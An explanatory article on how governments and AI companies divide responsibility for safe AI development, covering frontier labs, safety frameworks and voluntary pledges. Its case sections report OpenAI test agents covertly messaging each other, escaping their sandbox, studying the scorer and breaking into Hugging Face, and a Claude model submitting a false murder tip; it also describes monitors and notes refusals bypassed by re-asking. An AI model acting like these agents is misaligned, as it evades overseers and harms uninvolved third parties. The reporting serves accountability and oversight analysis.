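# Governments, technology companies and the norms of responsible AI development

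## The companies, the governments and what each controls

Norms of responsible AI development are shared expectations about how the makers of artificial intelligence should test it, release it, limit its use and answer for the harm it causes. Companies and governments have most of the influence over these norms. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable systems. Governments make law, buy technology, restrict trade and negotiate with one another, but do not train those systems. Much of the public argument about AI safety concerns how companies and governments should divide the work, whether companies can regulate themselves, and whether rivalry between states allows for caution.

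### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in October 2026. Because the definition is relative, the set of frontier models changes with every release. Legislators want a firmer definition and tend to use computing power instead. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), reports that California's 2025 statute on frontier AI covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Amazon and Microsoft are among the study's supporters. The two definitions can give different results. Rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores slightly lower on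 Epoch AI's index of ability but is well above the threshold, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how developers or states should behave, whether or not it is law. One norm is that developers should publish how they will handle severe risks from their models. Sixteen companies promised to do this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. This was a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The newest pledge of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI in general). In 2025 California put much the same norm into *binding law*, meaning rules that public authorities can enforce, with a statute that requires the largest developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

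The same norm can therefore exist as an expectation, a promise or a legal duty, and the consequence of ignoring it is different in each case. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, accepts that voluntary commitments are useful early in the life of a technology, but objects that without enforcement companies "pick and choose which guidelines to follow".

### Who trains frontier models

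Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. China has a longer and more unusual list of developers. It includes DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project; Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University; Moonshot AI; the technology groups Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei; and, since June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan.

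The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Chinese developers often release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter because the developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Estimates of how far the best Chinese open-weight models trail closed models vary with the test and the tester. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For skill at cyberattacks, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. In summer 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

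The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished software test built by CAISI. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the unpublished ones are probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, which removes the most obvious way to bias them.

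For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the lag almost vanished on one measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an independent testing company's composite index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the newest flagships of OpenAI and Google then scored 53, and that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead. Moonshot published the weights in early November. By then, a different ranking, based on users' real tasks, placed it first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). After a round of American releases that month, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the composite index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Four to eight months is a fair summary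 of the lag for 2026, though it widens and narrows as each side releases models.

Money explains part of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI spent even more.

The lag matters for safety because publishing weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are published, and users can remove whatever safeguards the model had. The institute's testers got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A precaution that relies on one company's control of access is therefore only temporary, and at the moment it lasts months rather than years.

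### What each side holds

| Holder | Resource | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Technical knowledge | Designing tests and safeguards; seeing what a model can do before outsiders can | The company has an interest in the result, as DeepSeek's figures beside CAISI's suggest |
| Companies | Access to the models | Watching use, banning users, repairing safeguards, withdrawing a model | Ends once the weights are public |
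| Companies | Talent | Building systems that few people know how to build | Staff can leave, and states decide who may immigrate |
| Companies | Computing power | Training models and running them for millions of users | Needs chips, electricity and building permits |
| Companies | The release decision | Choosing when a model goes out, to whom and in what form | Covers only the company's own models |
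| States | Legislation | Binding every developer in the jurisdiction, willing or not | Slow, and weak beyond the border |
| States | Courts | Compelling evidence, awarding damages, halting conduct | Need someone to bring a case, often after the harm |
| States | Procurement | Writing safety terms into government contracts | Reaches only companies that want the contract |
| States | Export control | Denying rivals chips, software or technical access | Rivals may find substitutes: Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, Gul reports |
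| States | Intelligence | Learning of foreign programmes and attacks that companies cannot see | Hard to share without exposing sources |
| States | Diplomacy | Making agreements with other states | The companies with the know-how may not be in the room |

Companies lack the authority to sign treaties, inspect a rival's data centre or make competitors follow rules, and no electorate chose them.

States mostly lack knowledge of AI. Governments paid for or supervised some of the research behind earlier digital technology, roughly up to the smartphone, but largely did not do so for AI. CERRE concludes that the state now has a "significant knowledge deficit" and that tighter control could send the technology down a dead end. That conclusion suits large technology companies, two of which supported the work, but its account of who did the research is hard to dispute. The deficit may not be permanent.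 AISI has tracked the abilities of frontier models since 2023, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware under conditions it chose. CAISI could do this because the weights were public. Releasing weights gives every government's testers full access to a model, but takes control away from the developer. Government testers need the company's permission to test a closed model before release.

The number of companies matters as well as their size. A government can monitor three large developers more easily than thirty small ones, but the three are harder to overrule because each has more bargaining power. CERRE adds that a state facing a few powerful firms is open to capture, in which the firms steer the officials who should supervise them. Washington's position is closer to that of a government facing a few powerful firms, while Beijing's is closer to that of one facing many small firms.

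### Who has the upper hand

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of corporate power in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a growing share of commerce, public debate and national security takes place in digital space, and that a few companies design that space, run it and decide who may do what in it. In his view, setting and enforcing the rules of a domain is a kind of sovereignty, so the largest technology companies are geopolitical actors alongside states, and an analyst who treats them as tools of their home governments will misread events. In 2023 Bremmer extended the argument to AI in "The AI Power Paradox", written with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running his own AI company. They argued that if private developers control the technology, governing it without them will fail.

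The reply is that companies govern digital space only for as long as a state lets them. A model runs in data centres, which stand on some state's territory and use its electricity. It needs advanced chips, whose sale governments can forbid. The company itself exists under corporate law, and courts uphold its contracts and patents. The clearest example is China, where the government reasserted control over the country's largest digital companies in the early 2020s, in what observers called a crackdown. Ordinary law can be enough to restrain a company. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance after Hollywood studios threatened to sue.

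Both sides can cite the clash between Anthropic and the US defence department in early 2026 as evidence. Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign entities. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, takes the episode as proof in the 2026 opinion article *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that public institutions had left basic ethical limits to a private firm. That reading fits Bremmer's view. But the department could punish Anthropic's refusal with a single administrative act, and Anthropic's recourse was to file a lawsuit, which meant turning to another branch of the same state.

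The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are persuasive about different situations. Bremmer is most persuasive about routine decisions, such as what to build, what to test and when to release, which officials often learn of after the company has made them. His critics are most persuasive about open confrontation, though even there the dependence they describe is on particular states. A company whose staff, data centres and chip suppliers are all in other countries has much less to fear from a government that can only ask it to leave.

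### States that regulate differently

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, sorted the main regulators into three models in her book *Digital Empires* (2023). The American model is *market-driven*. The state leaves companies wide freedom and trusts competition and private initiative. The Chinese model is *state-driven*. The government uses technology to pursue economic growth while maintaining social order and controlling what citizens communicate, and it expects companies to serve those ends. The European model is *rights-driven*. It uses legislation to protect individuals and restrain both companies and governments. Bradford also coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the tendency of European Union rules to spread abroad.

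Her label for the United States has become outdated fastest. CERRE describes three changes in federal policy within two years: President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, its revocation in early 2025, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats AI as a race the country must win and calls for federal intervention in areas ranging from energy supply and chips to standards. CERRE sees the plan as a move towards the Chinese approach, in which the state and companies work closely together. Meanwhile, California and New York have passed safety laws closer in spirit to the Biden order, and the administration has set out to challenge state AI laws, so a developer in San Francisco faces different demands from at least two American governments.

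China's course has been steadier. Its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and since 2025 the emphasis has moved to spreading AI through the whole economy. Regulating risk is a lower priority, though China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2021 and 2023. CERRE places Chinese firms under the state's direction, but "state-driven" does not mean a single national project. CERRE notes that the government has relaxed its control since the crackdown to revive growth, and the companies on Gul's list compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign firms.

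The European Union has both a binding AI law, the AI Act, and competition law meant to reduce the dominance of the largest firms. Most of these firms are foreign.

### Countries without frontier developers

Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have AI companies, but none that leads the field. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. CERRE, which calls such countries middle powers, says they have little control over firms outside their jurisdiction and would widen those firms' lead if they regulated the smaller ones at home instead. Harm from a badly made model would fall on their citizens while much of the profit went abroad. Most have settled for guidelines, existing law and regular talks with companies. They favour common international rules because they would otherwise have to follow rules set by others.

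Ramos thinks governments have more leverage than they use. Public procurement amounts to about 13% of economic output in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and contracts can require safety tests before a system goes into use. Governments can set conditions on access to their national markets too. She also suggests that they invest in smaller open models suited to local languages and needs rather than compete to build the largest ones.

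These levers are stronger for governments with larger markets. The European Union can set conditions for access to a market that no developer wants to lose. A small country that shuts out a supplier may hurt itself more than the supplier, particularly once its hospitals and ministries depend on the product. Open-weight models reduce that dependence because a country can run them on its own machines, and the developer cannot change or withdraw those copies. However, the strongest open-weight models come from China, and whoever runs a copy becomes responsible for its safeguards.

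## What responsibility for safe AI consists of

Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model, and the model gives a patient dangerous advice. The hospital was in charge of the safeguards, but someone will ask whether the developer was responsible too. They may mean whether the developer's training caused the fault, whether the developer owes the patient an explanation, or whether it should pay. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer if they use "responsible" in different senses.

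### Four senses of "responsible"

A party can be responsible for a harm in four senses. It is *causally* responsible if its acts or omissions helped cause the harm. It has a *duty* if preventing the harm is its job. It is *answerable* if somebody is entitled to demand an account of its conduct and judge the answer. It is *liable* if it has to pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar division in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), but he listed capacity, the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, instead of answerability.

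A party can be responsible in one sense without the others. A night guard has a duty to prevent burglaries but does not cause one that happens despite proper rounds. A minister answers to parliament for a clerk's mistake without having known about it. An insurer pays for a fire that it neither started nor had a duty to prevent. An AI *agent*, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, can cause damage but cannot pay for it because it owns nothing.

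### The work, task by task

Duty matters most for policy because it concerns harms that have not happened yet. Keeping AI safe is too large to assign as a single duty, but it can be divided into at least seven tasks. Developers currently do much of this work under their *safety frameworks*, which are published policies that specify which model abilities trigger which tests and safeguards.

| Task | Who does it now | For a company | For a state | For an independent body |
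|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Companies, in their safety frameworks | Knows its models best | Answers to the people who bear the risk | Can weigh the evidence with no sales at stake |
| Testing | Companies, with some tests by government institutes and non-profits | Has full access and can test during training | Can put every developer through the same test, and knows of secret threats | Has neither a product to sell nor an election to win |
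| Deciding on release | Companies, at times under government pressure | Can act fast and bears the commercial result | Can refuse on behalf of people who are not customers | Can certify a model, but cannot forbid it |
| Monitoring | Companies for closed models; whoever runs the copy for open weights | Sees the logs as they come in | Can combine signals from many companies and victims | Can check whether the company's alarms work |
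| Reporting incidents | Companies and victims, often by choice; California and the EU require some reports | Is often the first to know | Can compel reports and pass on warnings | Can collect reports without punishing those who send them |
| Responding | Companies and victims | Can shut the model down at once | Has police powers | Can look for causes when company and regulator are both at fault |
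| Compensating | Victims bear the loss unless they sue or settle | Earns the profit | Has courts that can order payment | An insurer or fund can pay quickly |

Companies appear in most rows of the second column, and for some tasks that is hard to avoid. Monitoring a model and stopping it mid-run require access and speed, and an official who has to write to the company first will be late. Companies have a weaker claim to tasks that settle a conflict between them and others. A developer has a duty but is accountable to nobody when it sets the limit, runs the test and judges the result itself, or when it decides whether its own accident is worth reporting.

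The White House Accord provides for external auditors. An independent body of this kind needs someone to fund it, give it access and act on its findings, and it can only advise if no company or state backs it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The two long accounts of the attack are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff members wrote the investigation with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research.

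OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It had switched off the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and had put the agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to have no internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

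Although the agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a store of software packages that they could all reach. Agents also used the store to get onto the internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in the platform's systems to gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories.

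OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents searching for the answers to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents spent most of their effort finding out how the scoring program worked, because their written reasoning assumed that it would check how they had reached each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents from studying the scorer.

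Many parties helped cause the break-in. OpenAI set the agents to work on tasks they could not complete. JFrog, which makes the package store, had shipped it with flaws that nobody knew about. Users of Hugging Face had left credentials in public places, and Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets in a way that let a malicious one run code. Hugging Face had a duty to its customers to fix that flaw, and it has done so. But only OpenAI could have called off the test, and it had several chances to do so.

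In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

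OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own fix against an incident it already understood, and METR's agreed scope excluded the fixes. If the estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with a method it was already using, mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research runs.

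Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in how much risk the tests could carry. In practice, the on-call staff who let the run continue in June set the limit, as did whoever restarted the tests in July. The model behind most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with fewer safeguards than its commercial version. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered any of this, so the decision to run a powerful model inside the company needs as much care as the decision to sell it.

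Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The decisive alert at OpenAI came only on 19 July, and it concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

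OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's post said that its security team discovered the strange activity, that Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on their side, and that the two teams then made contact. Each part is defensible, but few readers would guess from the post that Hugging Face had found the break-in first and published the news five days earlier.

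When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

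Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated with help from outside security specialists. METR's inquiry came closest to being independent. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned on two and twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data. The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work.

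But OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the text. The inquiry did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the safeguards. METR acknowledges that it knew its inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

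METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good one for openness, but OpenAI could have refused, and a party that can refuse to give an account is not fully answerable. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs, but both belong to the organisation under review. The Decoder reported that METR also wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

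At first, Hugging Face, the victim, told the public more than OpenAI did. In late July, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI had contributed, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI published its full report in August.

Hugging Face paid the initial costs of forensic specialists, rebuilt machines and new credentials simply because the damage happened there. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so a court or agency may still decide who owes what.

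### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" in the form and left the name and contact fields blank.

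Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it had never reached them.

Anthropic is responsible for the false homicide tip sent to Philadelphia police, even though liability hardly arises because there was little or no damage to pay for. It caused the tip by setting up a test in which a model could act on live websites. It had a duty to keep its model from misleading murder investigators, whether or not anyone was misled. It also owed the police an explanation. Police officials met Anthropic representatives afterwards, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg,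 2026).

The police also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The notice came 81 days after the submission. The delay before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip was a failure of monitoring, and any delay after that was a failure of reporting. The distinction matters for rule-making because a deadline that starts at discovery does nothing about slow detection, and may even favour a company that does not look very hard.

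Anthropic's searches that summer show how easily an incident can escape notice. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which was discovered in August after staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for outside review had improved the monitoring before METR read any of the transcripts.

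Anthropic now also has a real-time monitor. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks a model that tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then alerts a person. It might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because that model was meant to have web access and used a public form as any visitor could. Keeping such tests off live websites would have prevented the tip, and Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

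Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but the Philadelphia police had no comparable chance to notice anything wrong, because the tip was among the spam, where nobody had reason to study it. The case for letting a company decide whether to report is weakest when the people affected cannot see what happened, because they then depend on the company to tell them. Anthropic did eventually notify each agency involved and brief the White House. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which names none of the organisations, partly at their own request, though the Philadelphia police identified themselves.

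### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, which seems a fair assessment of the impact in Philadelphia. When the police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", they were objecting to a company running experiments on a murder inquiry without asking, not disputing the size of the impact.

People who argue that companies should set the acceptable level of risk usually don't address this kind of objection. They reason that nobody can sensibly limit a risk without knowing how large it is, and that only developers have the models, logs and specialists needed to know. This is supposed to show that only developers can set the limit.

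The premise about developers' knowledge is partly true. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attackers did but did not learn whose model they ran on, and METR depended on OpenAI for every transcript. But OpenAI's knowledge was badly scattered in July. On-call staff knew about a message board that their leaders did not know about, and ExploitGym's creators, who were outside the company, had pointed out that some tasks might be impossible. Three visitors with six days and the right files produced an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. Much of the developers' advantage therefore comes from access to information, which companies can give to outsiders voluntarily or be required to give by law.

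Probably nobody knew how large the risk was, either. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and its engineers probably could not have put a credible probability on it beforehand. When nobody can estimate a risk well, how cautious to be depends largely on values and less on technical expertise.

The right to decide that other people will bear a risk, which one might call *standing*, normally comes from their consent or from a public authority that answers to them. Even perfect knowledge of the risk would not give a company standing. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. OpenAI has standing to put its own servers at risk, but neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in a test.

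Some older industries split the work between regulators and operators. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should normally have to bear from a hazardous site. The operators, who know their plants, estimate whether they are below that limit. AI is not yet ready for such a limit, because nobody has failure records for teams of AI agents comparable to the decades of records a chemical company has for valves and pumps.

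A public body could still set limits on conduct. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outsider could have written that rule in June, and could check whether the company follows it, without knowing the probability of a break-in.

A better argument for letting companies decide is that ill-informed rules can do damage. A ban on testing models with their safeguards off would have prevented the July attack, but it would also have left everyone, including officials, knowing less about what the models can do. Another argument is that a national government has no mandate from people abroad who bear the same risks, although a company has none either. These are good reasons to consult developers on the rules and give them some freedom in how they comply, but they do not show that a developer should have the last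 word on risks to others.

Still, a company cannot put off every decision until there is a public limit on risk. On 7 July, somebody at OpenAI had to decide whether to restart the tests, and no public rule specified how much risk was acceptable.

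## Self-governance: how companies bind themselves

Developers try to decide in advance, and in writing, what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. This is the core of *self-governance*, meaning safety rules that companies write, apply and can change themselves. Some rules are a single company's policy, while others are pledges that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation.

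### From threshold to release

A safety framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before releasing it. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

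The companies use different terms but follow much the same procedure. A company tests a new model for a dangerous ability. If the model has reached the threshold set for that ability, or if the company cannot rule that out, the company puts the matching safeguards in place. Senior people then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The company publishes an account of its tests, usually in a *system card*, a long report released with the model.

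Companies built these rules around what a model can do because they can measure it. A tester can check whether a chatbot gives correct answers about growing a virus, but nobody can credibly estimate the chance that it will help to cause an epidemic. That risk also depends on how many people want to make a weapon and how many of them can get into a laboratory, and testers cannot measure either by testing a model.

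The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold.

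OpenAI cannot test for this directly, since that would mean asking novices to make a pathogen, so it uses substitutes. Its automated tests include questions about the steps from acquiring an agent to releasing it, laboratory protocols with mistakes to find, and questions about practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI can add slower studies with outside experts. These substitutes can overstate or understate the risk. A model that answers every written question may be little use to a novice whose cultures keep dying, and one that scores badly may improve once somebody connects it to a search engine and specialist software.

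The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has reached the threshold. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user, became the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

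When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI has to guard against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic monitors. A fast one picked out conversations about biology, and a slower one checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users who kept making dangerous requests.

The Advisory Group then looks at the evidence that the safeguards work and recommends whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which a safety committee of the board can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI publishes its findings with the release but may leave out details. Leaving them out is reasonable in biology, where a full list of what the model got right would help an attacker, but it means outsiders mostly see the company's own summary.

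Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of creating one without a human. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well as before deployment. Below Critical, the framework focuses mainly on deployment, so it was poorly suited to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

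The people who apply OpenAI's framework can also rewrite it. The Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and OpenAI's leadership decides, as it does for a release. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy were somewhat stricter. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in it. But the board did not need the Trust's consent, and neither company had to ask anybody outside. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

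A company's rules for itself are useful even though it can change them. The company sets the threshold before it has a finished model to sell, when it is easier to be strict. Staff who want to delay a release can cite the rules, and outsiders can compare versions and ask why a sentence was removed. California's statute requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, although they still choose their own thresholds.

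### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Companies started making joint promises shortly before the first frameworks appeared. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) by ANSI, the private body that coordinates technical standards in the United States. The companies promised, among other things, to make sure products were safe before introducing them to the public. Some pledges called for third-party oversight, but AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

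Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they committed to testing products internally and externally before release, protecting themselves against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders, labeling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks.

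Officials presented the companies' voluntary commitments as a stopgap. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies were taking steps "now" while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action".

Days after the first round of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and develops common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum can spread a good test from one developer to the others much faster than a legislature could, but it has no regulatory power over a member that ignores its advice.

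The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding and more international. The signatories included companies from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. This promise helped turn a practice of three American and British laboratories into an industry norm. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

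As written, that second promise is the strongest in any of the joint pledges. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting them high. Studies have since compared the companies' promises with their actions and found mixed results.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

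The signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists it as SpaceX. Both names refer to the same developer, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026.

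Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, although both made the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments. Both build their own models, and other developers rely on their data centres. The Accord also has no foreign signatories, so unlike the Seoul commitments, it includes no Chinese developer.

The Accord came soon after a series of accidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects its language about hacking with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All three companies had reported tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

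Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The Accord itself set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published deadlines that evening.

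| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
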